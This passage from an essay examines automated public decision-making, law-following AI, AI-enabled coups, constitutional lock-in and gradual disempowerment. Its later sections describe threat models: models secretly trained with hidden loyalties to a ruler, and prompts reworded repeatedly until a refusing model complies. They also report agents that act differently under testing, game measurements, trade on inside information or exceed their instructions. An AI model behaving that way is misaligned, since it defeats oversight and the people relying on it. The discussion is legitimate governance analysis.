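One of Sales's suggestions seems risky. English courts distrust reasons that officials produce after someone has sued, but he thinks they should be somewhat more willing to accept them from automated systems, which may not be able to give reasons on the spot. He adds that judges should examine such reasons carefully, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the result. But a language model can write a persuasive justification for almost any result in seconds, so courts have more reason to distrust late explanations from these systems than from people. A court should at least ask for the record made when the decision was made.

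Existing law can already demand a lot of public bodies that use automated systems. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025) describes how Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the rules breached the right to private life because they left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force had also failed to check whether the software was racially biased. The manufacturer had withheld the details as commercially confidential, but the court held that this did not excuse the police from finding out.

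Bridges only had to show that the police had not checked the software for bias, not that it was biased. The precedent is useful to anyone challenging a secret system, and Sales argues that such rulings also guide authorities in designing later systems. But few people can take a small benefit debt to the Court of Appeal, as the long use of Robodebt's averaging method suggests.

### Rights against automated decisions

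European data protection law gives people rights before they reach a court. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects, unless the person consents, a contract requires it, or legislation authorises it with safeguards. The word "solely" seemed to let an organisation avoid the ban by adding a person at the end of the process.

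The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exit in 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA said that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA and the bank could each have said the other was responsible, leaving her without the protection of Article 22. The ruling suggests that a score used by a public agency can count as the decision even when an official signs the letter.

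In February 2025 the same court ruled on explanations. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in terms she could understand. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to a court or regulator, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

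An agency could likewise tell the claimant with the part-time lodger that it would have paid her if he had not been registered at her address. The explanation would help her understand how the agency decided her case, although it may reveal a rule that no statute supports.

Britain has since relaxed its version of Article 22. Sales explains that, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the general restriction covers only decisions that use specially sensitive data, such as medical records. For other automated decisions, an organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not exempt it from these rules.

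The change may matter less to a welfare claimant than it seems, because governments could already automate by legislating for it. She needs a remedy that works, and a right to ask for a human depends on her using it. It will not protect someone who never responds to the letter, like most people in Robodebt's pilots, unless the agency holds off enforcing the decision.

The EU's AI Act classes AI that helps decide who gets essential public benefits as high-risk, and puts duties on the organisations that develop and use it. Developers must check their training data for bias and design systems whose output agency staff can understand. Before first using such a system, agencies must assess its effect on people's rights. They must also keep its logs and assign trained people to oversee it. Anyone seriously affected by a resulting decision can ask what part the system played.

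These duties have been slow to take effect. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied them to high-risk uses such as benefits from 2 August 2026, and gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in service into compliance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to as late as 2 December 2027. Huck notes that the legislature had not settled the matter by March 2026.

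The AI Act's definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's division by 26. Data protection law and ordinary administrative law would still have applied. An agency that treats the Act as a complete list of its obligations could overlook the kind of system with the worst record so far.

### Germany's municipal agents

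In March 2026 the German government began testing AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps toward a goal, in local government. It had announced tests in 17 municipalities, and Huck describes "autonomous administrative agents" at work in all of them. BMDS's *Deutschland kann KI*, the digital ministry's account, reports that 19 municipalities ran 20 pilots between March and May with products from nine start-ups. Some of the products were more modest than Huck's description suggests and only wrote up meetings or drew diagrams of office procedures. Others came closer to decisions about people, for example by checking documents for housing applications or summarising the files of people seeking German citizenship in Munich.

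BMDS reports that, to satisfy legal requirements, no pilot let AI decide a case or issue a decision automatically. An official checked the work and made the final decision. Each municipality took formal responsibility for the use of data under a short contract called a "Mission Agreement". The claimed legal basis for the agents is therefore that they do not decide anything. On that view, officials are using their existing powers, and section 35a does not apply.

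The German government has not ruled out fully automating administrative decisions. Jünger and Rupp (2026), in *Agentische KI und vollständige Verwaltungsentscheidungsprozesse in der Bundesverwaltung*, a parliamentary question from the far-right AfD, recount the government's earlier answer that full automation would depend, among other things, on the legal basis for using data, the effect on fundamental rights, human oversight and whether anyone could trace how a decision was made. They also rightly ask how the government will stop human review from becoming a formality once the AI has in practice settled the case.

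The results were mixed. A tool that helped people apply for assistance with care costs cut the average processing time from 85 days to 47. Another system, in the district of Borken, checked applicants' assets, which can decide whether they qualify. It was right 60% of the time, against a target of more than 90%. *Digitalministerium will KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung* (Menhard, 2026) argues that the ministry is promoting opaque, error-prone agents instead of fixing an underlying problem, that German offices keep their knowledge in documents rather than machine-readable data.

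An official in Borken has good reason to check the system's work while it is only 60% accurate, but will be tempted to sign without reading once the agents become reliable. Huck calls the result a facade. German law requires an agency to state the reasons that led to its decision, and the reasons in an unread draft did not lead the official to sign it. However, the same section excuses agencies from giving reasons for automated decisions where the case does not call for them, an exception that long predates language models.

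### Does the person in the loop notice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students with a highly reliable computer aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without the aid noticed 97% of the same events.

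Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether something similar happens in public decisions. In three Dutch experiments, published in 2023, participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance, which some believed came from an algorithm and others from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, including one with 1,345 civil servants. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whatever its source. The civil servants showed no such pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them wary.

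The finding suggests that officials do not give computers special deference, but people who trust an algorithm no more than an expert may still trust both too much. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined excessive trust more directly in a study published in 2025, in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from a fair one.

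Evidence from real work is more encouraging. For a time, a technical fault gave some families in Allegheny County the wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that call screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they had spoken to the person reporting the concern and could look up the family's records, so they had other information to weigh against the score.

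Sales proposes that oversight is meaningful only if the official has considered all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the result. An official with two minutes and a summary written by the software being overseen meets none of these conditions. Ben Green, who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022, concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies require, and that the policies can therefore make flawed systems look acceptable.

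Real review also takes staff time. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contractors. He was talking about IT and security tools, not decisions on farmers' claims, and he wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and constant monitoring. An official from the border agency disagreed at the same event. Still, a benefits office with a shrinking staff faces the same shortage of reviewers.

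Suppose an agency makes a million automated decisions a year. Having an official glance at each one for two minutes would take about 33,000 hours and might catch very little. Officials could instead spend an hour on each of 8,000 randomly chosen files, deciding it without seeing the software's answer. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, the sample would contain about 160 errors, enough to reveal the common causes. The officials would need to work from the statute rather than the software's specification, or they would repeat its mistakes. Sampling does little for people whose files aren't chosen, so the agency should use some of the hours it saves for appeals.

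### Which criteria the devices serve

| Device | Fuller's criteria it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statute permitting automation | Publicity about who or what decides; congruence, where it keeps software away from discretion | Whether the code matches the law |
| Notice and comment on a new formula | Publicity, prospectivity | Whether the formula is fair |
| Making the agency honour what its software sends | Prospectivity, congruence | Errors against the citizen |
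| A right to an explanation | Publicity and clarity, for the person who asks | Whether the rule behind the result is lawful |
| Court review with early disclosure | Congruence | Wrongs that nobody brings to court |
| Blind checks on a random sample | Congruence | Individual errors outside the sample |
| A quick sign-off on every file | None reliably, though it gives the citizen a name to complain about | Nearly everything |

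These devices protect stability least. None of them would have stopped the city from retraining its model while Ana was planning her café, though an older doctrine might have. Sales describes cases in which the UK Supreme Court held that people may be entitled to have an agency decide their applications under the policy it has adopted. If the city published which version of its model applied and until when, an English court might hold it to that version. Public authorities can depart from such commitments for good reasons, and a more accurate estimate may well be one. But fairness may require the city to hear from Ana before it switches, and so to tell her that a new version is coming.

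## Would highly capable AI hold rulers to the law or free them from it?

A court can order an agency to honour its published policy, but if the head of government tells the agency's staff to ignore the court, they have to choose whom to obey. Hobbes thought that laws could not govern because they were only words and paper, and a president's orders are also only words and paper until people carry them out. Rulers need soldiers, clerks and judges to do this, and some of those people may refuse an order they think unlawful. AI capable of doing most of the state's work could free rulers from that dependence, or it could refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do.

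### Soldiers who took their time

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. The general he put in charge banned all political activity, including parliament's, and troops entered the National Assembly. But 190 of its 300 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law, about two and a half hours after Yoon's announcement. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the members out, but the troops never did. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said that parliament had been able to vote because citizens resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

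A ruler who wants to break the law usually needs many helpers. Suppose a president needs 20 commanders to obey an unlawful order, and each is 90% likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12% (0.9^20). But real commanders watch one another, so either obedience or refusal can spread through an army.

This safeguard often fails. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, but the next official in line dismissed him that evening. Officials also refuse lawful orders. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent paratroopers to escort the students in. The court's order was carried out because those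 soldiers obeyed the president.

### Twenty copies of one commander

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for human helpers in a coup. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. An insider at an AI company could secretly train its models to serve him, and governments might then put those models into their armies without knowing about the training. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and develop weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

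If 20 copies of one model that is 90% likely to obey replaced the 20 commanders, and all the copies responded to the order in the same way, the chance that the whole force obeys would be 90% instead of 12%.

The president can also keep asking. If a model refuses a certain order 99% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others, a president who tries 200 different wordings has about an 87% chance of getting at least one yes. A general who has refused once will remember it and may call a journalist. A fresh copy of the model has no memory of the earlier attempts, so they may go unnoticed unless the system records them and somebody outside the president's office can read the record.

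Armies still consist mostly of people, software cannot occupy a parliament, and generals would notice a plan to replace them. These are good reasons to think the danger is not immediate, but they get weaker as governments hand over more work to AI. A plotter would also be taking a risk, because once he had removed the people who could stop him, he would have nobody to send against the AI if it did something he did not want.

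The best objection is that a government need not use AI that obeys one man. If the 20 copies reliably refuse unlawful orders, no unit will carry them out, whereas no one could be sure that 20 human commanders would all refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable systems.

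### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general design for AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Such an agent should be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. It should refuse unlawful orders, and refuse to use unlawful means to carry out lawful ones. The alternative is what the paper calls an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would get its boss into trouble.

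The law restrains human officials partly by threatening them with prison or a lawsuit, and these threats have little effect on software. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who needs daily medicine to keep his sight. He insults a guard, and the warden retaliates by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine. The prisoner is permanently injured, but he can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and forged the note, he could not sue it, because the American statute he would use covers only a "person". He could not sue the pharmacy staff either, because the note had deceived them. If the state also had strong legal immunity, he would have nobody to sue.

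A legislature could close that gap by making the state pay, though the money would not restore his sight. Governments are also hard to deter with lawsuits. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists immunities, pardons and the state's greater resources among the reasons. Few of the scholars at the workshop disputed that the threat of liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than it restrains its officials.

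O'Keefe and colleagues would make a government show that an AI system rigorously follows the law before giving it a sensitive job. Banning AI agents from government would be simpler, but they doubt that this is wise, because the public would lose the benefits, rival states might not hold back, and governments may need trusted AI to supervise other AI. To enforce the requirement, courts could strike down directives issued by systems that fail it, and chip makers could build hardware that runs only certified agents. The chips would be hard to evade, but whoever certified the agents could then switch off much of the government.

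Kolt and colleagues treat law-following as one part of a research programme they call legal alignment. Besides making AI comply with the content of the law, researchers could teach it lawyers' methods for interpreting vague instructions, and could base its relationship with users on legal concepts such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. They prefer law to values chosen by a company, because in a democracy the public has some say in making the law. Yet Kolt observes that obeying the law is not among the "hard constraints" in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

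Both proposals have trouble with a ruler who controls the legislature. In March 1933, after Hitler's government had arrested many of the Communist deputies and driven others into hiding, the German parliament passed an act that let his cabinet make laws by itself, even laws that departed from the constitution. A strict reader might have refused to recognise the act because of how it passed. But an AI civil service that checked only whether a current statute authorised each order would have served the regime from then on, giving it rule by law with fewer people in a position to object.

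Kolt and colleagues say a well-aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They also warn that an AI choosing which laws to obey could erode the rule of law, and suggest international human rights law as a possible standard. Using that standard would build a thick conception of the rule of law into the AI. Someone with a thin conception, such as Raz, could agree that the AI should refuse to help with genocide, but would say it was putting justice above legality. A short list of absolute refusals seems safer than a general licence to judge statutes, because people can read the list in advance and argue about it.

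Some of the workshop's participants worried that giving AI agents legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build them. Others thought duties alone would not work, because a court could hardly decide fairly whether an agent had broken the law unless the agent had procedural rights, such as a right to counsel. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, takes from Spanish law an example of something that has legal duties without being a full legal person.

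### A court order the president calls invalid

Instructing AI to follow the law helps least when two branches of government disagree about what the law is. Suppose AI agents run the government's payment system, and a president freezes $2 billion in grants to cities that have opposed him. A district judge rules that the freeze is unlawful and orders the government to pay within a week. The president's lawyers reply that the ruling is void because the judge had no jurisdiction, and they tell the agents to keep the money frozen.

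Similar disputes already occur. Vice President JD Vance wrote in 2025 that "Judges aren't allowed to control the executive's legitimate power", although Newsday reported that President Trump said he would abide by court rulings. When a judge ordered the administration to tell federal agencies to disregard much of an executive order against the law firm Jenner & Block, the government's letter added that it still considered the executive order necessary, a position PBS described as seemingly at odds with the ruling. By May 2026, *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) was reporting open defiance. Judges can have defiant officials taken into custody, but Good Morning America noted that the marshals who would do it work for the Justice Department.

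The payment agents could follow any of four readings of the law:

| Whose reading the agents follow | What happens to the money | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The president's | It stays frozen | The president judges his own case |
| The district court's | The cities get it | One judge can direct every agent in the government |
| Their own | It depends on the model | The developer's training settles a constitutional dispute |
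| The one they predict the Supreme Court would adopt | It depends on the forecast | Many disputes about executive power never reach a court |

The president's reading has some legal support. American presidents can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could make AI staff refuse to follow them. A president can also defy a judge without being a tyrant. In 1861, at the start of the Civil War, Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the army to bring John Merryman, a suspected secessionist held without charge, before him. The general in command refused because President Lincoln had authorised him to suspend the right of detainees to be brought before a judge. Lincoln asked whether "all the laws, but one" should go unexecuted to avoid violating that one, and historians still disagree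 about whether he was right.

Following the district court fits ordinary legal practice better. American law normally requires people to obey an injunction until a court lifts it, even if the judge was wrong to issue it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1967 against Martin Luther King Jr. and other ministers, who had marched in Birmingham, Alabama, despite an injunction. Agents that obeyed first and left the appeal to the lawyers would get most cases right. But the Court left room for an exception when an order is transparently invalid, and the president's lawyers claim that this one is. The agents would have to decide whether that claim was serious or a pretext.

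AI agents could also spread one judge's mistake very quickly. Human officials take time to learn of a ruling and consult their lawyers, whereas a thousand agents might change their conduct within a minute. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should be the first to hear disputes about the law governing such agents. This would make it harder to seek out a friendly judge, and less likely that one judge's unusual theory would control the whole government.

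If the agents used their own judgment, they might reach conclusions that no court has ever accepted. Predicting the Supreme Court would tie them to a human authority, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that the forecast would have to leave out some real influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge. The prediction would also be partly circular, because the Court's decision could depend on whether it expected the agents to obey. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the Court held that President Jefferson's secretary of state had wrongly withheld a man's commission as a justice of the peace, but that it had no power to order the commission's delivery. This left Jefferson with nothing to disobey, and many historians think the Court was avoiding a confrontation it would have lost. A court that could count on AI staff to obey might rule more boldly.

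The agents also cannot stay neutral by doing nothing, because inaction favours whichever side wants nothing to happen. If they refuse to act on the disputed order, the money stays where it is and the president wins. In a dispute over whether he may deport someone, the court would win if they refused.

The AI's choice therefore largely decides which branch prevails, which makes it a constitutional actor. Human officials face the same choice, but no single clerk can settle it for the whole government. If the legislature has not said whose reading the agents should follow, that will depend on the developer's training or the president's instructions. A statute could require the agents to obey any court order that no higher court has suspended, and could guarantee an appeal within days. A president who was sure the order was void would then need a human official to freeze the money by hand and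 risk being held in contempt. That would preserve some of the old safeguard, as long as the government still employed people who knew how to freeze the money themselves.

### Keeping to the rules when nobody is checking

Such a statute would achieve little if the agents obeyed it only during tests. Kolt hopes that AI can adopt what Hart called the internal point of view, in which people treat a rule as a standard for their own conduct and not just as a threat. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI need only act as if it had that attitude. Either would be hard to verify because, as Kolt notes, AI agents often recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently.

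The way developers train and measure models may add to the problem. Kolt also writes that agents tend to game measurements by finding shortcuts that appear to reach a goal but depart from it. If a government graded its AI staff on whether ministers were satisfied, the staff might learn to satisfy ministers even when the statute required otherwise. A test of lawfulness could fail in the same way. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers who aim for high scores on such a test may produce systems that break the law in ways that are hard to detect.

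Some AI systems have already broken rules. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which systems engaged in insider trading, and in 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions. Kolt says that explicitly telling an agent to comply with the relevant law helps in some cases.

Incidents like these are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, but they cast doubt on both hopes about AI staff. If an agent exceeds its instructions, nobody could trust it to enforce a constitution, and a would-be dictator could not trust it with his army. The danger of perfectly obedient AI and the promise of perfectly lawful AI both depend on more control than developers have yet demonstrated.

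### A constitution that never wears out

If developers do achieve that control, a government could use it to preserve its laws for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever human minds can, could uphold a constitution for millions of years or longer. Constitutions decay partly because officials die, their successors have other values, and people forget what the words meant. AI officials need not die, and if one changed, the government could restore it from a stored copy of the original. If a new kind of case arose, the government could consult a stored AI system with detailed knowledge of the founders' intentions.

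Storing several copies of the constitution makes it much more durable. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted in any year, and the system repairs the copies every year by majority vote. With three copies, the chance that most of them fail in the same year is about 0.03%. With nine, it is about one in 80 million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently. If the founders' intentions were misread at the start, all nine copies would contain the same error and the vote would preserve it.

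The argument also requires a state that no rival can overthrow and AI that keeps its goals indefinitely. The best objection is to the second condition, since researchers cannot yet establish what goals a model has, let alone guarantee that it will keep them for a million years. But a constitution would not have to last that long to cause trouble. Fuller valued stability because people need to plan, and a few decades of stability are enough for that.

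The US Constitution of 1787 required states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and it barred any amendment that would restrict the slave trade before 1808. It would have been a disaster if officials had enforced those terms perfectly and for ever. But a constitution enforced by AI could still allow amendments. Only the amendment procedure would need to be permanent, and AI officials could protect it from a president who wanted to cancel elections.

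That procedure would have to be easier to use than the American one. In 1896 the Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 it held that segregated schools violated the same amendment, though its text had not changed. Judges have often updated old constitutions this way when formal amendment was too difficult. AI officials who held everyone to the founders' intentions would prevent this, so later generations could update the constitution only through the formal procedure the founders had left them.

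### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Rulers might also escape the law without a coup or a broken constitution. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. A general strike hurts a government within weeks if half its revenue comes from taxes on wages. If AI did nearly all the work and the companies that owned it paid nearly all the taxes, the same strike would do the government little harm. Elections could continue, but officials would have less reason to keep them fair or to care about the result.

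People could gradually lose the ability to understand and control the law. Kolt quotes the paper's warning that the legal system might become "not just complex but incomprehensible to humans". He adds that AI agents that help write the law could end up writing rules for themselves, for example by relaxing cryptocurrency regulations that hinder their own transactions. Each change might be lawful and even sensible, so there might never be an unlawful order for anyone to refuse.

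States that live off oil offer a rough comparison, since many of them tax their citizens lightly and ignore them. But Norway, which has enormous oil revenues, remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. The best objection to Kulveit and colleagues is therefore that institutions can preserve citizens' political power after they lose their economic power. Law-following AI could help, because a government that cancelled an election would lose its AI staff, much as it might now face a general strike.

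But Norway's institutions still depend on Norwegians to run them. People decide for themselves whether to strike, and a government cannot quickly retrain them. If it could retrain its AI staff, it could end their refusal to follow orders, so someone outside the government, such as a court or an independent agency, would have to approve any change to the rules about which orders the staff must refuse.

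A government could also become too weak to serve its citizens. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier borrow the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor, where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to control the state. AGI could push a country out of this corridor on either side. The state might use it to watch and control everyone, or private groups with better AI might ignore a state that could no longer enforce its laws. A tax office that used only human staff for fear of tyranny might face companies whose AI agents found a thousand new loopholes a day.

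Nobody can measure the corridor, so any government that wants more power can say it is still too weak. A government can also be on both sides of the corridor at once, helpless against a large AI company and overbearing towards a benefit claimant. Court cases are a more definite test. The government is still under the law if a claimant can win against it and get her money, and the largest AI company is under the law if the government can win against it and the company obeys the ruling.
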